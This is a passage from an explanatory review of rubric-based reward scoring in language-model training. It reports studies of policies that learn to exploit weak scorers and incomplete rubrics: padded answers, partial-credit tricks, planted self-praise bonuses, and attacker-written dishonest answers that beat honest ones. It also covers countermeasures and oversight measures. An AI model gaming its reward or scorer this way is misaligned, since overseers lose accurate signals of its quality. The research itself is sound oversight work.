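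| | Weak scorer, start to end of training | Strong scorer, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak scorer, about two thirds of the new credit the policy was getting was worthless in the panel's view. The weak scorer's reward kept climbing, while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong scorer, the two rewards stayed close together and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend.

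The rate is a little hard to interpret on its own because a policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria will gain and lose credit by chance. Once real improvement stops, these chance changes make up a larger share of the new credits, and the rate could rise even if the policy weren't getting better at fooling the scorer. But chance changes can't explain why the panel's reward fell while the weak scorer's rose.

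HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, provides further evidence. GPT-4.1 graded the policies' answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The policy trained with the weak scorer improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong scorer reached 31.9% and stayed near that level. Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation of a weak scorer. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

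Better scoring reduces the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar for much smaller judges, with 1.7 billion parameters. Policies trained against them eventually earned very high rewards, whether or not the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. When a stronger model scored the same policies, the scores of those trained with non-reasoning judges fell to a very low level. The scores of those trained with reasoning judges also fell, but by less and from a higher peak. The stronger model was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as a training scorer.

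The remaining 15–28% with the strong scorer is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all their models' verdicts on separate answers with those of medical and science experts. On a measure that averages accuracy on passes and failures, the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong scorer therefore matched the experts about as closely as the panel checking it did, so we can't assume the panel is right where the two disagree.

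### How scorers get fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs and sorted them into three types. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | The answer says "monitor the kidneys", and the scorer infers a warning that the drug can damage them |
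| Something related counts as the thing itself | 29.4% | The criterion asks for one specific blood test, and the answer mentions blood tests |

The weak scorer made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both scorers, in both subjects and throughout training. The most common mistake, about a third of the cases, was giving credit when only one part of a two-part criterion was met, even though the scorers had been explicitly told to give credit only if every part was met.

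These mistakes look encouraging for oversight partly because of how they were sorted. A patient person with the rubric and the answer could catch most of them without knowing much medicine, but GPT-5.4, which wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, was told to describe only the logical structure of the failure and leave out all medical content. If a scorer gave credit because it lacked the medical knowledge, that mistake would still have been sorted under one of the same three headings.

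The list suggests some practical improvements, such as splitting two-part criteria and asking for exact statements instead of topics. These changes make rubrics longer, though, and only a person who already knows the answer can ask for an exact statement.

### A good scorer with a bad rubric

The other kind of failure appeared even with the strong scorer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy's answers at the end of training with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without them. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither judgment was a tie, the panel favoured the trained policy with the rubrics and the starting model without them.

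The judges without rubrics also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were almost three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. They covered more but were worse in every other respect.

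Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because it is easy for a rubric writer to list the facts, warnings and headings that a good answer should include, but much harder to list all the ways an answer might be misleading, unfocused or overstated. When a language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for these prompts, 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a statement, a disclaimer or a clear style. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of something bad, and less than half of that 8.6% concerned false statements.

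With those proportions, a policy that meets an extra 10% of the presence criteria, by weight, gains 9.0 points out of 100, which is more than it could lose by failing every absence criterion (at most 8.6 points). In the experiment, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is roughly what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, given a weighted sum in which extra content can offset lost accuracy.

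The account is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They did not train a policy on rubrics with more weight on absence criteria to test whether the decline went away. For a given prompt, meeting more presence criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53), more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). It had no relationship with the proportion of claims that were false, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims.

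The judges without rubrics also had criteria. They were given the five separate qualities in the table, which include conciseness and relevance, and told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The 78.4% therefore partly reflects a second, shorter rubric that penalizes padding. A frightened patient might well dislike padding too, but no patients or doctors took part in the comparison.

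A repeat on HealthBench's prompts gave a weaker result. Ratings for overall quality fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, and the rubric and the judges without it moved in those opposite directions on 33% of prompts instead of 70%. The quality ratings may have fallen less because the policy's answers grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's rubrics putting more weight on absence (22.5%). But that can't explain the smaller fall in quality ratings, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them.

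Better scoring also reduced this kind of damage. When GPT-5.4 compared the policies with their starting models, overall quality had fallen by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak scorer and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it had fallen by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Each of the four settings had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Countermeasures

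One countermeasure is to keep changing which criteria count. In the usual method, a trick that satisfies "well organised" is rewarded at every step and on every prompt with a similar criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a new random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt were scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remained comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the scorer.

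Dropping criteria at random might discourage tricks, as a small example shows. Suppose two answers both beat their group's average by 4 points on the full rubric. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers still lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1 and falls to 0 only 1 time in 16. Training therefore gets a noisier signal about answers that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

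They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on two outside tests. The 8-billion-parameter policy's scores were as follows, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
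| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the policies' peak scores, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Stopping training at the peak would have worked far better than either, since even the policy without dropout had reached 67.5. But identifying the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per word as the training scorer.

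Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria didn't adequately describe a good answer. A rival approach, which gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Random removal works less well when several criteria in a rubric express the same requirement. If three criteria do so and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise the trick still earns reward. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

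The medical gains are less reliable than they look. Nearly every setting had a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria removed. One run had a late score of 26.2, which is 3.0 points higher than without dropout, while the other scored 23.1, which is no gain. The 2.8-point advantage for removing groups is over the second run, and it disappears against the first. The 7-point improvement in science is more convincing.

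Dropout is also as likely to remove an essential criterion as a minor one. Half the time, a policy that failed to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would lose no reward for it. Yang and colleagues mention protecting essential criteria from removal, but they haven't tried it. And dropout can't add criteria that are missing from the list.

Another countermeasure is to look for missing criteria before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write bad answers that a rubric would give full marks. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric that checked only the city's name gave full marks to an answer that placed Paris in Asia. If a separate judge agreed that the flaw was real and serious, another model revised the rubric. The revision was kept only if the bad answer now lost marks and a reviewer approved. The cycle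 ran for up to seven rounds.

The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Policies trained on them did better in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method is a sensible use of a capable model, and it tries to fix the rubric instead of the scorer. But it depends on the judge recognising the flaw. Any model can recognise that Paris isn't in Asia, but an attack on the rubric for the nine-drug treatment plan would succeed only if the judge could tell that a high-scoring plan was bad.

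### When there is no stronger judge

Most of this evidence depends on a judge that is better than the training scorer, or at least different from it. Overseers of a superhuman policy would presumably use their best judge as the scorer, so they would have no better judge to check it with.

Testing a model on new prompts with the same scorer doesn't show whether its answers improved, because a trick that earns an undeserved high score on one prompt will usually earn one on the next. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards on held-out rubrics rose along with the training reward, which suggests that the policy did more than memorise its training prompts. But the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet measured how well their scorer agrees with people or with other models. In all four of the Scale AI runs, the training scorer's reward peaked at or close to the last checkpoint,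 so it gave no reason to stop training early.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known flaw in the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Because they knew which part of the reward was undeserved, they could watch the policy learn to exploit it without consulting a better judge. Exploitation took hold in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training, while the same training without the bonus reached 47.4.

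Policies were quickest to exploit features that already went with good answers. In training on instruction following, certain favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the policy began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy began to exploit it only at step 478. This makes oversight harder, because a flaw that accompanies good work is also the hardest to notice. Two settings showed no exploitation, but the researchers suspect that longer training might have produced it. The experiment shows how a policy exploits a flaw the researchers planted, but overseers would still have to find flaws they don't already know about.

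Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the policy typically gives each token a probability of 0.6 when given the rubric and 0.4 without it. The gap is then ln 0.4 − ln 0.6, or about −0.41. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

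In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With the weak scorer, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the scorer's own reward continued to climb. An overseer with no panel could have used the gap to decide when to stop training. The results for the two larger policies were similar.

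The measure works because the policy's answers are much better when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel already gave the starting model 0.75 with the rubric, while training with the weak scorer never got the policy above 0.38 without it. The gap therefore compares the policy with a good target it could already reach. Mahmoud and colleagues needed the panel to show that the target was good and stayed good during training. On a task where nobody can judge the answers, overseers would have to assume both.

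Using the gap as a measure also assumes that the rubric is sound. With the strong scorer, the gap kept narrowing until the end of the medical run, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts in that run.

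## Who writes the criteria when the model knows more than people do?

Either people or a model could write the criteria for judging superhuman work, and both options have a drawback. If people write them, they will include only what they know to ask for, so the criteria will miss any quality that people don't have a name for yet. If a model writes them, people have to judge its criteria instead of its outputs, and they may be no better at that.

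Suppose a superhuman model adds a sixth criterion to the doctors' list for the treatment plan: "the dose of the fourth drug falls by a third after day ten". The doctors can easily read this criterion, but they can't tell from reading it whether it is the most important one in the rubric or useless.

### When a criterion is easier to judge than an output

Letting a model write the criteria would still help if people could judge criteria more reliably than outputs. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) makes a similar claim about coding agents that are better or faster than the engineers responsible for their work. He thinks the engineers can no longer judge every change to the code, but can still judge the project's decisions and contracts, such as which team owns a piece of data and what units it uses. These are "short, stable, human-approved and far fewer than the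 changes", and an automatic check can then compare each change with them. Gholinejad marks this as opinion, and he built a tool based on it but reports no measurements of the tool's effect. He doesn't discuss rewards, but criteria would play much the same role in training as the decisions and contracts do in his proposal.

Part of his case is about volume. Suppose agents make r changes a day, people can read c of them, a share b of the changes relies on outdated information, and a reader catches such a change with probability d. The number that slip through each day is

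r × b × (1 − ρd)

where ρ is the share of changes that people read, which is c/r once r exceeds c. If people can read 100 changes a day, b is 0.2 and d is 0.8, then 4 of the 20 bad changes slip through when agents make 100 changes. When agents make 1,000, 184 of 200 slip through. A fixed list of criteria stays the same length however many outputs the model produces.

That argument works for Go and colleagues' thirteen criteria, but less well for rubrics written for each prompt. In the Scale AI experiments, 500 medical prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 each. At that rate, the 12,519 prompts used in training would need more than 300,000 criteria, of which doctors could check only a sample.

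How hard a criterion is to judge also depends on how specific it is:

| Criterion | Is it the right thing to ask for? | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient benefits | Anyone can agree that it is | Nobody may be able to tell |
| Every dose is within published limits | A doctor can say | A pharmacist can look it up |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | Only a specialist can say | Anyone who can read can check |

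The last criterion is easy to score because it contains the answer. Making a criterion more specific moves the difficulty from the person who scores the output to the person who approves the rubric, who has to know that the stated facts are true. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) required each criterion to state the facts needed to apply it. On one test of telling good answers from bad, their rubrics improved the weakest of five scorers by 8.1 percentage points and the others by 6.7 to 7.5. The researchers suggest that such criteria reduce how much a scorer has to know. This explanation is sensible, although the difference between scorers is small and the weakest scorer gained least on another of their three tests.

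A mistake in a criterion also does more damage than a mistake in a verdict, because it leads the scorer to misjudge every answer it compares with that criterion rather than just one. Gholinejad acknowledges the equivalent problem in software, where a check against an outdated record will approve any change that matches the record.

His own data also give some reason to doubt that written guidance is stable. Among 452 popular software projects on GitHub, almost half had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how he counted. This suggests that people don't always keep such files up to date, though it doesn't prove the instructions were wrong. Medical criteria would also need to be updated as medicine changes.

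### Learning what to ask for by reading answers

People rarely know all their criteria in advance. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that people needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but discovered and settled on some of them only while grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

For ordinary work, people can revise an incomplete list of criteria as they go. A doctor might read a plan that would keep the patient in bed for a year, notice that the list omits exhaustion, and add it. She can do this because she sees what is wrong with the plan. If she can't assess the nine-drug plan, reading it won't show her what her list is missing. She might still notice that the plan is badly organised or hard to follow and add criteria about that, so her revisions could shift the list towards surface qualities and away from the patient's health.

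Criteria drift therefore casts doubt on whether people can write good criteria for work they can't judge. They could revise their criteria on easier work and then use them on harder work, but the harder work may fail in ways the easier work never does.

### Finding criteria in data

Software could also find the criteria. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) introduces a method that turns a collection of texts into a list of yes-or-no features in plain English. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five features that distinguish it. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and discards any feature that applies to fewer than 5% of the texts.

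The method then chooses among the remaining features by measuring how much each helps a second language model predict the original texts. The model should predict a text's wording better when it is given the text's features. The method adds the feature that improves prediction most, then repeats the process with the already chosen features included.

Bravansky and colleagues applied this to 1,000 preferred answers from each of the two collections that Go and colleagues used. GPT-4 scored answers on the new features, and they fitted weights to human choices as before. They compared the results with those from Go and colleagues' features, which they count as 14. Accuracy is how often the model predicts which answer people chose, and the win rate again compares the selected answer with a random one.

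| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| Best 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| Best 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| Best 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

With 14 features each, the discovered list predicted people's choices as well as the experts' list on SHP and somewhat worse on HH-RLHF. With 50 features, the discovered list predicted better than the experts' list on SHP and nearly as well on HH-RLHF. But using more features did not lead to better selections, and the SHP win rate with 50 features was not far above the 50% expected from random selection.

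So experts don't have to write the list, at least for ordinary conversation. But the method still relied on people's judgements to pick out the preferred answers and to set the weights. It also looks for features that help a model predict typical texts, which may not be the features that matter. For example, the 5% rule would remove a fatal feature of a treatment plan if it appeared in only one plan in a thousand.

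There is some evidence that this filter can hurt performance. In a separate experiment, the researchers took 500 groups of tactics for getting language models to produce harmful content and reduced them to 20 features. The short list worked about as well as the full set overall, but was worse at producing varied successful attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a success rate of 60.6% compared with 71.2%. The researchers suspect that Gemini is vulnerable to rare tactics that the filter removed.

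The method could be more useful for identifying patterns in a model's output than for judging whether they are good. For example, it might reveal that a superhuman model's treatment plans often leave two days between stopping one drug and starting another. Doctors might never have thought to look for that pattern, and they would then have to work out whether it was a good idea.

### Reading criteria out of a preference model

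Criteria can also come from an existing preference model, which may have learned from millions of human choices. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that searches for a written rubric to explain what such a model rewards.

For each pair of answers, the preference model gives a probability that the first is better. A language model judge then estimates the same probability using a candidate rubric. The search looks for the rubric that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two probabilities are. If the preference model gives 0.73, the divergence is about 0.002 for a rubric that leads the judge to 0.70 and about 0.39 for one that leads it to 0.30.

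The search uses reinforcement learning. A policy writes several rubrics, the judge tries each one on many pairs, and training makes the policy more likely to write the more successful kinds. The next round uses a prompt rewritten to include the results of earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to preference models trained on the choices of two groups, one that resembled ordinary ChatGPT users and one made up of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The first group's rubric ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, with concrete results "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." It also favoured confident answers that accept the user's premise. The experts' rubric favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, which may partly explain why the rubrics differ.

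In another test, the rubric ARGO derived from a preference model for web pages put more weight on content and appearance than on whether the page worked. The researchers could see this in an example where the preference model had favoured an attractive page with broken buttons.

These examples are good evidence that a criterion can be easier to judge than an output. A person comparing two answers may choose the more confident one without noticing that it contains a mistake. Anyone who reads that a reward scores concrete results highly despite inaccuracies can see the problem without knowing the subject of either answer. However, these criteria are general, and people already know that accuracy matters.

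The rubric is also only a partial account of what the preference model rewards. For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the preference model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, while rubrics trained directly on people's choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the preference model smooths out noise in the human data, and no rubric could agree perfectly with choices that are partly random. But the comparison is hard to interpret because their post leaves unclear whether both figures measure agreement with the same labels. Even at 76%, the rubric gets about a quarter of pairs wrong, and an overseer can't tell from reading it what the preference model is doing on those pairs.

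As the rubrics became more accurate during the search, it also became harder to see how their criteria combined into a score, as with Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation. Early rubrics for the experts had explicit limits, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for an answer with invented citations. Later ones used percentage weights. The most accurate ones dropped most of the limits and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

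Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear how reliably overseers can remove a bad preference by editing the rubric. Deleting the criterion "uses a confident tone" might not help if the judge still rates confident answers as more helpful, or if the policy learns another way to sound convincing. They propose training policies on edited rubrics and measuring whether the intended behaviour changes without new problems appearing. Until someone does this, overseers who can read the criteria can't assume they can control what a policy learns from them.

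ARGO also has a more basic limit for overseeing superhuman work. It can reveal what people rewarded, including preferences they would be embarrassed to see written down, but it can't recover knowledge that their choices never reflected.

### Principles from people, details from models

Some researchers keep adding criteria during training to address changes in the policy's behaviour. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy's answers with reference answers and uses the differences to suggest new criteria. If the policy starts to praise itself, for example, comparing its answer with one that contains no self-praise could lead to a criterion against it. Yang and colleagues object that such methods can respond only to behaviour that the policy has already produced. For superhuman work, somebody also has to decide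 whether a difference from the reference answer is a fault or an improvement.

In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people write general principles, and a language model uses them to write specific criteria for each pair of answers. The principles cover which kinds of criteria to prefer, how to weight them and which failures are unacceptable. This approach comes closest to meeting Gholinejad's description, because the principles can stay few and short even as the number of specific criteria grows.

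The language model first lists the important differences between two answers, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. It gives a verdict on each criterion, from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). The result is the weighted average of the verdicts. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of 1, −1 and 2, the result is (3 − 2 + 2)/6, or 0.5 in favour of the first answer. Where a program can check something, such as a word limit, the outcome of that check goes into the reward separately.

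Experts wrote the first version of the principles. A model then proposed additions, deletions and changes, and a search kept the versions whose verdicts best matched people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. This model received each version's overall accuracy but never the pairs themselves. For particular subjects, the researchers added principles after studying where the system disagreed with human labels, and experts approved the edits.

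The following figures show how often several versions agreed with the preferred answer on two tests. Jia and colleagues didn't report the last version's result on the first test.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese part |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Experts' original principles | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| Criteria written before seeing the answers | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Answers visible, but no list of differences first | 88.9% | 80.6% |
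| No principles for particular subjects | – | 80.9% |

Automatic editing improved considerably on what the experts had written, but it used people's choices as the standard. Those choices would be unreliable on superhuman work, so the editing might produce principles that reproduce people's mistakes more faithfully.

Writing criteria before seeing the answers lowered scores by 4.5 points on one test and 6.8 on the other. Like Shankar's graders, models seem to write better criteria once they have something to compare. This makes it difficult to have people approve specific criteria in advance. In this system the model writes a new list for every pair, so people can realistically review only the principles and a sample of the lists. A policy might even learn to write answers that lead the model to focus on differences that favor those answers, though Jia and colleagues didn't test for that.

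They did train a policy on the system's verdicts, and it averaged 71.3 over five tests, compared with 68.4 when they used a conventional preference model. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on another, EQ-Bench, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The results are encouraging for general-purpose training, but we can't tell from them whether a model will apply human principles correctly to work that people can't follow.

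A sound principle can be applied wrongly. Almost anyone would approve the principle "Use only claims that the evidence supports", but the next experiment shows how a capable model can turn a principle like this into a criterion that rewards an unsupported claim.

### Criteria for questions without an answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* tests whether rubrics written by language models reward honest answers or confident inventions. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, because there is too little evidence, the task has a false premise, or credible sources contradict each other. An honest answer has to say that the evidence doesn't support the requested conclusion.

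One task asks for the probability that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The answer must be a single percentage with no hedging and must be faithful to the evidence. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospitalized patients, so no one can calculate the percentage from it.

Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with seven criteria worth 100 points. One criterion gave its full 20 points to "0.0%" because there was no trial evidence, which treated a lack of evidence that the drug works as evidence that it doesn't. Another gave 15 points for expressing no uncertainty. An answer that stated a probability of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that explained why nobody could derive the number scored 36.

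In the main experiment, eleven models each wrote rubrics from the question and the evidence alone. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and tried to write an answer that would score as high as possible, honestly or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this attacking answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then compared the attacking answer with a certificate, a detailed statement of what an honest answer must include and must not claim. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one.

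This happened on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. The researchers also picked 45 hard tasks on which attacks had beaten at least two of three earlier rubric writers, so the figures in the last column are high partly because of how those tasks were chosen.

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
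| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

More capable models generally wrote rubrics that were harder to exploit, which is a reason for optimism about letting models write criteria. But the attacker stayed the same throughout, whereas in training a more capable rubric writer would probably face a more capable policy.

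Specific criteria often gave no more protection than generic ones. On the hard tasks, the researchers also tried a single, deliberately poor rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. Attackers exploited it 64% of the time, and seven of the eleven models' rubrics did no better. The researchers suggest that a criterion such as "state the threshold" shows an attacker exactly which false claim to make. Specific criteria don't have to cause this problem, since the rubrics from the other four models, Opus 5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6, did better than the generic one.

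Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The exploitation rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be due to chance, and the evidence for it is weaker after accounting for the three comparisons.

Rubrics built directly from the certificates did far better, with no successful attacks on any of the 45 hard tasks. Good criteria can therefore protect these questions from this attacker. But the same certificate supplied both the rubric and the standard for deciding whether an attack was dishonest, so a mistake in the certificate would affect both.

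Such mistakes do happen. Models had drafted the certificates, other checks had followed, and one researcher had inspected all 169 by hand. In an early version, the certificate for a question about vitamin D accepted the answer "No, it does not reduce mortality", although there wasn't enough evidence to say. The researchers corrected it, and later found that three of their own "honest" reference answers didn't fully meet the written requirements or agree with the sources. They knew that every question was a trap and had all the evidence in front of them, which made their job easier than approving criteria for a superhuman model's medical answers.

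The measured rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. On the 45 hard tasks, the researchers kept the rubrics, attacks, scores and certificates the same and changed only the model that decided whether each attack violated its certificate.

| Checker | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

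All 15 attacks that Opus 5 caught were among those the other two caught. Opus 5 may have been too lenient, or the others too strict, and the experiment can't settle which. Even a detailed written standard evidently leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it. The 8% to 26% figures came from Opus 5, so another checker might have given much higher ones.

A smaller test without an attacker was more reassuring. For 18 of the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the rubric picked the best. In five tasks none of the answers was honest, but in the other thirteen the rubric never picked a dishonest one. Overall, it picked dishonest answers 28% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Faulty rubrics can still be useful when nothing is trying to exploit them. However, the researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which puts more pressure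 on a rubric than choosing among five answers does.

### Attacking the rubric first

One remedy for answers that exploit a rubric is to repair the rubric against them before training, as Yang and colleagues do with RubricArmor. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. The gain came mostly from having a concrete bad answer to work from. When the attacking model only described possible flaws in a rubric, the figure was 71.7%, and when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but didn't try to make them bad, it was 72.8%. Longer rubrics don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one set of tests.

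This could also help human overseers. Someone who can't tell whether a criterion is too loose may notice when shown an absurd answer that satisfies it. A doctor reading the ivermectin rubric might pass over the line about 0.0%, but would probably object to an answer that used the lack of trials as proof that the drug had no chance of working. People need examples to discover their criteria, as Shankar's graders did, and the attacks would supply them. This would only work if people could see what was wrong with the examples.

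Yang and colleagues also tested trained policies on 1,000 difficult health conversations, using physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The training prompts were general conversations. Training on the repaired rubrics raised the average scores of three policies from 25.2 to 27.2, from 28.9 to 32.2 and from 35.3 to 37.9, while training on the unrepaired rubrics added less than one point in each case. The gains are modest, and a language model did the grading, but they contrast with the large losses on physicians' criteria after medical rubric training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

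The method's weak point is the judge that confirms each flaw. As a sensible precaution, the judge doesn't see the rubric, but it is the same underlying model that writes, attacks and repairs the rubric and reviews the repair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the revised rubric. More generally, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

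The ivermectin task shows how that could happen. RubricArmor's published tests don't include such tasks, but if its model equated a lack of trials with no chance of benefit, it would write that mistake into the rubric. When the attacking step produced an answer of 0.0%, the judge would accept it, and the mistaken criterion would stay. Using a different model as the judge would help if that model didn't make the same mistake. A person could check the ivermectin criterion, but to check the dose of the fourth drug after day ten, the overseers would need evidence from outside both the models and their own judgement, such as trial results.
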